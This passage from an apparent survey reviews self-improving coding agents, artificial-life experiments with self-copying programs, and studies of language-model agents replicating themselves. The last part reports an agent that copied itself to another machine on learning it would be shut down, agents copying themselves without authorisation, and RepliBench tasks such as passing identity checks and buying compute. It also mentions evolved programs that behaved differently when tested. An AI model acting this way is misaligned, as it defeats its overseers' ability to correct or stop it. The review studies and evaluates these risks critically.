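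Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore rates a potential parent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It divides the number of tasks the whole clade has solved by the number the clade has tried. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its offspring 8 of 30, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its offspring 21 of 30. If both had the same number of offspring, the Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A, which solved 60% of its own tasks against B's 40%. The new rule favours B, because B's clade has solved 58% of its tasks and A's only 40%. The measure resembles Harris's lineage exponent, which also rates a program by its line of descent. Ancestors stay in the archive, so one can become a parent again long after its descendants have done well on their tasks.

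To allow for chance results and limited evidence, the program draws a random success rate for each clade from the range that the evidence makes plausible, then picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few tests has a wide range, so it still gets picked sometimes. After every task, the program also decides whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so an agent that keeps failing soon stops using up tests.

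With the same starting agent and 800 task attempts each, the two systems compared as follows:

| Benchmark | Start | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 40.0% | 53.3%, in 1,231 processor-hours | 56.7%, in 517 |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 27.1%, in 2,385 | 30.5%, in 347 |

The SWE-bench difference is only two tasks out of 60, so the time saved is the clearer result. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the best agent's score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 new tasks from a related benchmark, it solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved one task fewer with the same language model.

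Wang and colleagues also prove that, given each clade's true potential, the program could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine, which relies on proofs. The theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that every edit uses the same amount. In practice, the program has only an estimate of each clade's potential, based on past results. People still wrote the new rule, so it removes none of the system's outside parts, but it makes better use of the same benchmark.

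### Learning from relatives

The two earlier systems normally edit an agent in response to one failure at a time. A single failure is poor evidence of what is wrong, because a task may need an agent to find the right file, understand it and test its change, and one failure doesn't show which of these steps went wrong. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, adds two kinds of comparison.

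In the first method, an agent sees its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a weakness they share. In the second, it sees how an agent from another lineage handled a task that it failed. If the other agent succeeded, the failing agent tries to work out what the other did differently and writes something similar into its own code. No code passes directly between them, but the offspring still gains a trait from outside its own line, so the second method departs from the single-parent tree in Harris's model.

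Liu and colleagues ran both systems with Qwen3.6-35B, a small open model, and allowed each 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 78.3% with the new system, so the two differed by three tasks out of 60. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the score rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the Huxley-Gödel Machine and to 93.2% with the new system. The new system's Polyglot score was 79.7% without the comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without those across lineages.

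The improvements also carried over to harder tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the agent that had evolved on Polyglot solved 26.7%, up from 16.7% for the starting agent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent fell to 13.3%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had the resources for only a few independent runs, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Like its predecessor, the system leaves all the outside parts in place, but it changes the information a parent has when it edits itself.

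### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine's diagnosis step is poorly suited to tasks other than coding. Outside coding, getting better at the task also does not help the agent improve itself, because an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not get better at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems by removing the diagnosis step. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The meta agent's first instruction was little more than to modify any part of the code.

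The researchers tried this on two tasks besides coding. In one, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers. In the other, they wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the test was a movement they had not practised. The table gives median scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
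| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same, with the diagnosis step rewritten by people for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with an unchanging meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format. Hyperagents did at least as well as the version that people had adapted, without needing that adaptation, though the differences between the two were not statistically significant. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original system.

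Some of the self-edits changed how later agents would work. Meta agents wrote tools to record scores across generations and created a memory file for conclusions. According to one entry, an edit had over-corrected a reviewer that was too harsh, and the new version accepted 94% of papers. In another case, the code detected that an agent was accepting 99% of papers, and accuracy rose from 49% to 63% after a correction.

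People still set the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of iterations and, in the main experiments, the rule for selecting parents. In a side experiment, the agents could also rewrite the parent-selection rule, which started as random choice. They reinvented several standard search methods. Scores averaged 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the hand-written formula, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Yu and colleagues, whose agent also edits its own instructions, kept a hand-written rule for choosing parents.

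### Evolving the evaluators

The Red Queen hypothesis in biology holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to scoring. Some agents in the system do a task, such as writing code or papers, while others judge the results, and both kinds evolve.

The program divides a run into periods and uses one judge throughout each, because scores from different times would not be comparable if the judge changed constantly. During each period, it also tests other judges against a fixed set of human or objective verdicts. If the best of these does better on that set than the current judge, it takes over at the end of the period, and the program deletes the scores that depended on the old judge.

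On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the system used both ordinary tests and an evolving code reviewer to guide its search. The best agent passed 82.1% of new tasks, compared with 75.0% when the tests alone guided the search. The unevolved agent passed 68.8% with the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at the same low reasoning effort. With the model set to high effort, the unevolved agent passed 83.0%.

Evolving judges matter more where no benchmark exists. With them, the share of AI-written papers that a separate panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The judges were more lenient towards AI-written papers than human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias by collecting papers that a judge had accepted before being replaced, and rewarding new judges for rejecting them.

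Using an evolving judge is the largest step away from a fixed fitness function among these systems, but people still supply the scoring program, the language model and the verdicts that decide which judge takes over. It also doesn't create an ecosystem by itself, since the judge still scores candidates for a program that controls reproduction. Other researchers have kept more of the evaluation out of the agents' reach. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation.

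| System | Main change | Outside part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents edit their own code | The separate, unchanging editor |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Descendants' results determine a parent's score | None |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Agents learn from comparisons with relatives | None |
| Hyperagents | The improvement procedure can edit itself | The hand-written diagnosis step |
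| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Judges evolve along with the agents | The unchanging judge |

### Whether improvement compounds

Improvement compounds if each gain makes the next one easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some indirect evidence that this happens. Agents that were better at editing code seem to have produced fewer offspring that lost the ability. When evolved agents did the editing, 51.3% of the offspring could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did it all.

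In a more direct test from *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robot training, stopped them from changing further, and had them improve agents for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 iterations, the best agents reached a median score of 0.630, compared with 0.0 with the original meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the full benefit (0.620), while transferring only the task agent gave little (0.100). The procedure for making improvements had therefore improved in a way that was useful on an unfamiliar task.

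The advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test, in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent improved faster at first, but after 200 iterations they reached 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that began from scratch. The difference was not statistically significant. If improvements had compounded, the gap would normally have grown. Zhang and colleagues report that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations, and they do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

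The fixed tests may be one cause of this plateau. On DeepSWE, the search with an evolving reviewer kept finding better agents after the search with fixed tests had stopped improving. The unchanging language model is another likely limit. An agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but the Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves that for future work because training is expensive.

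## Experiments with self-copying programs and open-ended evolution

Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine edit their own code, but the surrounding program still selects the parents and stores the offspring. Researchers in artificial life, which studies lifelike processes in software and other artificial systems, have built software environments in which programs copy themselves and nobody selects the parents.

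The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the earliest experiments with self-copying programs. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that self-copying affects selection as well as reproduction. When a simulator copies the candidates, its author has to decide in advance which ones it will copy. Programs that copy themselves can succeed in ways the author never thought of, including at each other's expense.

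### Tierra

Tierra is a simulated computer with its own machine language. Its programs share one memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup, and four rules govern them:

- Memory: a program can write only to its own block and to one more block that it reserves for an offspring, but it can read and run other programs' code.
- Processor time: the system gives each program a short turn, over and over. Ray could adjust the length of the turns so that selection favoured large programs, small ones or neither.
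- Copying errors: the system flips a random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copy. Less often, it flips bits elsewhere in the soup or makes an instruction misfire.
- Removal: once the soup is 80% full, a "reaper" removes programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and those that make errors move up.

"Without the reaper, the creatures would live forever," Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger, and there would be no room for new ones.

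Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate random changes better than ordinary machine code. The language has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a short marker pattern instead of using a numerical address.

Ray started each run with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions. The program finds the markers at its own beginning and end, subtracts their positions to get its length, and reserves a block of that size. It then copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and executes a "divide" instruction, which makes the copy an independent program. At Ray's error rates, between 3% and 8% of the copies contain a copying error. After the system had executed about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs filled the soup and the reaper began deleting programs.

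### Parasites and defences

One parasite arose when a single-bit mutation turned the marker in front of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those instructions into its offspring, which lacked the copying routine.

An offspring without the copying routine cannot reproduce on its own. But if it sits next to a full-length program, its search for the missing routine continues into the neighbour's code, and it runs the routine it finds there. This parasite does not directly harm its host, but it competes with it for space and has much less code to copy. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

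Hosts resistant to the parasites then evolved. When Ray put a parasite between two programs of a certain 79-instruction type, it reproduced a little and then died out, although it could coexist indefinitely with the original 80-instruction program. Some later parasites evaded this resistance.

Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control instead of handing it back, and replaced the parasite's record of what to copy. From then on, the parasite's processor time produced copies of the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and filled the soup with their close relatives. Some of their descendants could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that exploited these groups then evolved.

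Ray did not write a score that rewarded any of this. The 45-instruction parasite did well in a soup full of hosts but would have left no offspring in one without them, so its fitness emerged from its interactions with other programs. Ray did supply the first copying routine, the protection of each program's memory and the reaper's bias against programs that make errors.

### Avida and the evolution of a complex function

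Tierra's programs evolved new ways to reproduce but little else. Barricelli had already tried to make self-copying numbers evolve other abilities. As Ashford and colleagues recount, when two organisms competed for the same place, he made them play a game called TacTix, and only the winner could reproduce there. The organisms got better at the game over the generations.

Avida combines self-copying with other tasks in a similar way. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complicated ability can evolve. Each population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 programs. A program placed its offspring in its own cell or a neighbouring one, and the offspring replaced whatever was there. The first program had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. At the experiment's error rates, about 80% of its offspring were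 exact copies.

Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The simplest doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was "nand", and EQU needs at least five of them, along with other instructions to move the data.

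| Functions that earned processor time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more distinct programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first row. Simpler functions had to be useful before EQU could evolve, but no particular one was necessary. In each of the 36 versions of the experiment that left out one or two rewards, at least one of the ten populations evolved EQU.

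Lenski and colleagues could trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU first appeared at the 111th mutational step, and 35 of the program's 60 instructions were essential to it. Simpler functions also depended on 22 of those 35. The mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed one of the simplest functions, cutting the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

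Lenski and colleagues argue that rewarding the intermediate steps did not rig the experiment, because evolutionary theory requires such steps. The rewards matter for the comparison with AI research because they make Avida a mixture of selection for goals people chose and selection that arises from self-copying. People decided that EQU was worth a 32-fold increase in speed, and 20 of the 23 mutations that first produced it would have been harmful without that reward. But extra speed only helps a program that copies itself, and a program can also gain by copying more efficiently, without anyone rewarding it.

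### Self-copying from random programs

Tierra and Avida both begin with a hand-written self-copying program. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started from random bytes instead. Their soup held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and programs can change their own code.

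In each round, or epoch, the system pairs programs at random, joins each pair into one 128-byte string, runs it, and splits it in two again. The system never adds or removes programs. If the first half of a string happens to contain code that copies that half over the second, the split produces two copies of the first program.

The researchers detected this with high-order entropy, which is the information per byte calculated from the frequencies of the byte values, minus the size per byte after compression. For random bytes, both numbers are about 8 bits, so the difference is close to zero. A soup full of copies of one program may still contain many different byte values, but it compresses to almost nothing, so the difference is large.

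Self-copying programs took over in about 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. Three comparisons helped to explain why:

- In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover happened 3 times in 1,000, so the random starting programs seldom included a successful copier.
- When the researchers added one hand-written copier to the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. Most copiers therefore vanish before they can spread.
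- With no random mutation and a fixed schedule of pairings, about 50% of long runs still produced a takeover.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying arises mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. A follow-up from the same Google team qualifies this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognises a self-copying program directly, before it has spread. They could then count how many programs each method goes through before it finds one:

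| Method | Programs tested per self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps to align the copy | 94,000 |

The last two methods show that interaction between programs is not an especially good way to find a self-copier. They don't show that blind chance is enough, because they benefit from human knowledge of the language. Interaction is still essential once a self-copier exists, because the copier needs other programs to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues blocked the system from building longer copied passages out of shorter ones, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

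Whether self-copying programs take over also depends on the language. In a variant of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. No takeovers occurred in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest SUBLEQ copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. Seeded copiers quickly took over in both versions, so the languages could sustain self-copying, but it did not arise from random programs.

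### Copying and problem-solving in the same 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave the programs in such a soup a task besides copying. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each in the machine code of the Z80, an 8-bit processor. They divided the population into 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so even x² requires a loop of additions.

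In each epoch, the system tests every program on three values of x. A program that gets all three right has a 100% chance of interacting with another program, minus a penalty for slow calculation, while one that fails has a 30% chance. With the usual penalty, a correct program that used half of the 512 permitted steps has an 85% chance. The interaction works as it does in BFF. A program that solves its polynomial but can't copy itself therefore gains only more interactions that it can't use, and its neighbours soon overwrite it.

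Both abilities evolved from random bytes, though not smoothly. The first successful copiers were chains of "load" and "push" instructions, each pair of which copies two bytes. Copying the whole program this way takes all 32 bytes, so the number of solved polynomials fell as these copiers spread. Later, copiers based on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, took over. They need only a few bytes and leave the rest free for arithmetic, and the number of solved polynomials rose again.

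LDIR copiers also survive mutation better, so they still took over, though more slowly, when Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks. When the researchers removed LDIR and similar instructions from the language, programs evolved an explicit copying loop instead. This loop consistently replaced the chains when there were tasks, but had not done so after ten million epochs without them. The human-written tasks had therefore changed how the programs reproduced, although they never measured reproduction.

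Because of the penalty for slow calculation, many programs evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they stopped early only during tests. These programs distinguished tests from interactions using one of the processor's registers, which holds the value of x in a test and zero in an interaction. Some Avida organisms had similarly evolved to behave differently under test.

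As in Avida, programs needed easier tasks in order to solve hard ones. Programs usually interacted with neighbours in the same niche, but 5% of the time the partner came from anywhere in the population. The populations solved nothing harder than linear functions when there was no contact between niches, and they did badly on the harder polynomials when there was too much. Cicala and colleagues also gave the entire population one polynomial at a time, which put 32 times as many programs on each task. The programs then solved at most 15 of the 32 polynomials, even when they earned partial credit for near misses.

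### What counts as open-ended

Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms some 600 million years ago by Ray's dating. Open-ended evolution would keep producing new kinds of things, as life on Earth has, without settling on a final state. Researchers disagree on what this requires. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) distinguish two camps in artificial life. One requires only continual novelty, while the other also requires that complexity be able to grow without a limit fixed in advance.

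Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley proposed four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution in 2014. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce, new individuals must create new ways to meet it, individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their form must not limit how complex they can become. Tierra's parasites are an example of the second condition, since each new type of host gave other programs a new way to reproduce. The Z80 soup fails the fourth because no program can exceed 32 bytes.

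Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, dropped the requirement that the system should evolve at all. They call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the T-th product after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

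Novelty: for all t and T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose a system designs aircraft, and an engineer who has seen ten designs predicts the 20th with an error of 5 and the 30th with an error of 8. The series meets the condition for novelty because the later design is harder to predict. If seeing five more designs reduces the error on the 20th to 3, the engineer is learning from the series. The system is open-ended if later designs continue to be harder to predict and seeing more designs continues to improve the engineer's predictions.

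Each condition rules out a kind of noise. A television showing random static is learnable at first, but once the observer knows the distribution of the dots, it shows nothing new. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, each change is new, but earlier channels don't help to predict later ones. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse could not learn from the aircraft designs, and a being that already knew everything about flight would find none of them novel.

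Continual novelty can be a weaker requirement, since the unrelated channels might satisfy it. But the definition by Hughes and colleagues is broader in another respect, because it does not require a population, heredity or reproduction. They consider AlphaGo, which improved at the board game Go by playing against itself, to have been open-ended for human players because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from.

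### POET and changing opponents

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) shows how an evolutionary algorithm can be open-ended in this sense without self-reproduction. The algorithm is meant to invent problems while solving them. It keeps a population of simulated obstacle courses, each paired with a two-legged walker. The surrounding program mutates the courses to create new ones, trains each walker on its own course, and occasionally moves walkers to other courses.

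These transfers work as stepping stones because a walker may learn a skill on one course that another course requires. POET eventually solves courses that direct training cannot. Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended because mutation produces courses an observer could not have predicted, while each mutation is small enough that a course's ancestors are a good guide to it. However, neither the courses nor the walkers copy anything. *Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimisation.

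In POET, the problems change because the program mutates them. Problems can also change because competitors improve, which is called the Red Queen effect. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues studied this effect in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) using Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and compete to crash one another. In every round, a language model mutates warriors, a version of MAP-Elites keeps a varied archive of them, and the best one joins the list of champions that warriors in the next round must beat.

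The fitness function rewards both survival and killing. In a battle between two warriors, it distributes two points at a constant rate, split equally among the warriors still running. A warrior that eliminates its opponent halfway through gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second, while the loser gets 0.5.

Kumar and colleagues first evolved warriors against one fixed opponent at a time. As a group, these warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of 294 human-designed warriors, but the average individual did so against only 27.9%. Over successive rounds of evolution against earlier champions, warriors did increasingly well against human designs they had not faced during evolution. One evolved warrior beat or tied with 84.5% of those designs.

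Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they fared against different opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way insects and mammals evolved eyes independently. Playing against the last ten champions instead of only the latest one led to 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Some warriors copy their own code around the memory to make themselves harder to kill. The surrounding program handles reproduction between rounds separately, selecting parents using a score that people wrote. A warrior that fills the whole memory with copies therefore has no offspring unless the program selects it as a parent.

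### How researchers measure open-endedness

To judge whether a system is still evolving, researchers can use evolutionary activity statistics, which record how long selected components persist in a population. López-Díaz and colleagues object that researchers have to choose the components in advance, and that the statistics may not show when a component takes on a new function. In Tierra, for instance, researchers could track single instructions or whole programs, and might get different results. A newer set of measures called MODES covers several aspects of open-endedness, but some of the measures make sense only in Avida.

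López-Díaz and colleagues propose Ω as a measure of one aspect of open-endedness in systems that move through a set of distinct states. Ω is high when a system keeps entering new repeating patterns and stays in each for a while. It falls to zero if the system settles into one pattern permanently or never repeats anything. In their tests the list of variables was fixed from the start, so Ω could not detect changes that add a new variable, as the appearance of a new organ might.

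An evolving population can stay active without growing more complex. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) tested what happens when an evolving population loses its fitness function. Organisms in Genesis survive by meeting physical constraints, such as an energy cost that rises with genome length. Seven of 12 runs stayed active for 10,000 generations, meaning that typically at least a tenth of the changes to genomes lasted more than 500 generations. But in all seven, the complexity of the organisms, estimated by compression, levelled off at between 140 and 155.

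Genesis also shows how much a program can still depend on its designer's choices without a single fitness score. One part of the program tightens or relaxes the constraints to keep 70–90% of the population viable. Another cuts back dominant lineages and brings back old genomes when variety runs low. Without either part, over 90% of runs failed. The program also picks survivors by comparing them on qualities that Sharma chose, including energy efficiency, so "no fitness function" here means that the program doesn't use a single score.

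### Why most of these systems plateau

Several systems stopped progressing when they reached the limits of what their designers had provided. The Z80 programs were limited by their length and could not share a calculation. POET must stop once its walkers can handle every course that its description of terrain allows, and a much larger space of courses only delays this. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, produced less and less novelty after about a month of training. More tasks and a larger network both extended its abilities.

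Uniform surroundings seem to be another reason these systems stop evolving. Ashford and colleagues report that Barricelli's numbers formed organisms under one set of rules but did not evolve indefinitely, and that they stayed active for longer when different patches of their world had different rules. Niches had a similar benefit in the Z80 soup.

However, letting organisms change their surroundings isn't enough. In ten runs of 50,000 generations, Sharma let the organisms in Genesis release a long-lasting chemical. In ten control runs, they used the same amount of energy but no chemical appeared. Behaviour was equally simple in both groups. Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws may prevent open-ended evolution and plans to let the laws evolve, but a plateau in one system is weak evidence for such a general claim.

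An experiment's set-up can also make evolution slow down. In Digital Red Queen, warriors' behaviour changes less in later rounds, partly because each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition. A new champion changes the contest far more when it is one of two opponents than when it is one of 20.

In some very simple models, patterns keep growing. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review models in which patterns of any size compete, and a hash function (a fixed rule that turns any input into an apparently random number) gives each one a score. There are vastly more possible large patterns than small ones, so some larger pattern nearly always has a higher score. In one version with no spatial layout, patterns kept growing but lost most of their variety. In a later version on a grid, patterns kept growing and stayed varied.

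On the grid, the average score rose at first and then fell because crowded patterns interfered with each other. Whether a pattern spread no longer depended only on its score. Competition between close neighbours led to larger patterns, and variety was greatest when the program scored two rivals together in about 40% of contests. But the scores are arbitrary numbers, so a larger pattern isn't better at anything except reproducing. The models show that patterns can in principle grow in size without limit, which is a much weaker result than unlimited growth in ability.

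### Darwinian parts and little capability

Set beside the engineered systems, the self-copying programs have more of the parts of Darwinian evolution and can do far less:

| System | What does the copying | What decides which candidates reproduce | Abilities that evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs | Emergent fitness | Copying, parasitism, resistance |
| Avida | The programs | Emergent fitness and rewards that people chose | Comparing two strings of bits |
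| Z80 soup | The programs | Emergent fitness and a test that people wrote | Calculating polynomials |
| Digital Red Queen | The surrounding program | A score against earlier champions | Winning at Core War |
| AlphaEvolve | The surrounding program | A score that people wrote | Faster matrix multiplication, better use of data centres |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents write the edits, the surrounding program does the rest | A benchmark | Repairing software |

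Part of the gap arises because the programs have to copy themselves. Cicala and colleagues ran a version of the Z80 soup in which the system copied the programs, so they didn't have to use any of their 32 bytes for reproduction or risk damaged copies. This version solved more of the hard polynomials. Programs that had to copy themselves reached their solutions in more varied ways, but this variety did not improve their performance. An engineer who only wants solutions therefore has good reason to leave reproduction to an outside program.

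The source of variation probably matters more. Mutations in Tierra, Avida and the Z80 soup are random changes to a few dozen instructions, while AlphaEvolve's mutations draw on what a language model learned in training. Language models would be unusual replicators because they would start with abilities learned in training rather than evolved.

All the self-copying programs also ran in closed environments. Ray chose this because a program that evolved in real machine code might become a virus that kept changing and was hard to eradicate. Outside the simulated computer, a Tierran program is only data, no more dangerous than a text file. Core War's language is artificial too. Z80 code can run on a real chip, but Cicala and colleagues ran theirs in an emulator with 64 bytes of memory, just enough for a program and its partner.

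## Experiments on language models that reproduce themselves

The self-copying programs in Tierra and the Z80 soup were tiny and ran inside simulated computers. Language models are far larger, but their weights are ordinary files, so an agent that can run commands may be able to copy them and run the copy. Several groups have tested whether agents can do this. In November 2026, Hintze went further and built language models whose offspring inherit mutations.

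### Tests of self-copying

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested agents built on two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They chose models whose weights anyone can download, because a copied agent that relied on a company's servers would stop working if the company shut them down. They told each agent to create a running copy of itself on the same machine but did not explain how. A trial succeeded if it ended with a separate, working copy that did not depend on the original.

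The Llama agent copied itself in five of ten trials and the Qwen agent in nine, and neither refused in any trial. In some of its failures, the Llama agent did not realise that the copy needed a running model of its own. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that its model was blocking the copy and shut the model down, which ended the run. Pan and colleagues also told agents to make a copy and then tell the copy to replicate, and some of these chains worked.

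In a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the same group tested agents built on 32 models. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual machine. The agent had to log in, transfer its weights and code, and start both the model and the program around it. The researchers supplied the login details and a suitable machine, but the agent had to find and install some of the necessary software.

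Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The two best agents, with models of 32 and 123 billion weights, succeeded in seven trials, and one with only 14 billion weights succeeded in three. Success rates rose with the models' general ability (a correlation of 0.69).

BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* raises the main objections, which are that the agents in the first study were following orders and needed the tools that the researchers gave them. The 2025 study partly addresses the first objection. In one scenario, an agent was told to keep the system running and preserve ongoing processes during an upgrade. It read that the upgrade would permanently shut it down, and it copied itself to another machine. Müller and colleagues cite this study as evidence of self-replication without explicit prompting. That is accurate, but telling an agent to keep the system running comes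 close to telling it to copy itself, and Pan and colleagues describe a single case without giving a success rate.

Later evaluations tested whether agents copy themselves during ordinary work. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), agents ran an online service under heavy load or with scarce resources, without any instruction that mentioned replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) measures how often agents replicate out of control and how far the replication goes. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a 100% success rate at replication but behaved very differently under realistic pressures, so the ability to replicate did not reliably indicate the risk.

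The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test the component skills of self-replication separately. Its tasks cover obtaining weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it in place. Some require the model to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing time from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025.

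These models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and keep it running. The tasks are simplified, and to replicate in the real world, a model would have to succeed at every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four about 13% of the time.

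Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) reports that models copied themselves to other machines without authorisation in an experiment by Palisade Research. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes the newest laboratory result, from Anthropic in October 2026. Models with under 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps in replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic projected that small models would replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

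Outside experts disagreed about how much this matters. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was worth considering but that its likelihood was unknown. The forecast is the weakest part of Anthropic's case because it extends a trend from simplified tests to real networks.

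### Why an exact copy does not evolve

Müller and colleagues acknowledge that self-copying by today's models is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Self-copying does not start evolution either, as long as the copies are exact. Suppose a model has made 1,000 copies of itself, and the owners of the machines find and delete 900. The remaining 100 have the same weights as the deleted ones, so they survived because of where they were or by luck. If they multiply to 1,000 again, the new copies will be just as easy to find as the old ones.

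Some bacteria that survive an antibiotic may be resistant mutants, whose descendants inherit the resistance. Exact copies of a language model have no such differences, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero for every inherited trait. Copying can still be dangerous, since a model that spreads widely may be hard to remove, but selection will not make it better at spreading.

Hintze therefore looked for ways in which a language model could reproduce with inherited variation, and compared five:

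| How the model reproduces | What offspring inherit | Source of variation | Cost of one offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file |
| It writes a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Errors in writing the text | Training a tiny model |
| It copies its weights and mutates them | The weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
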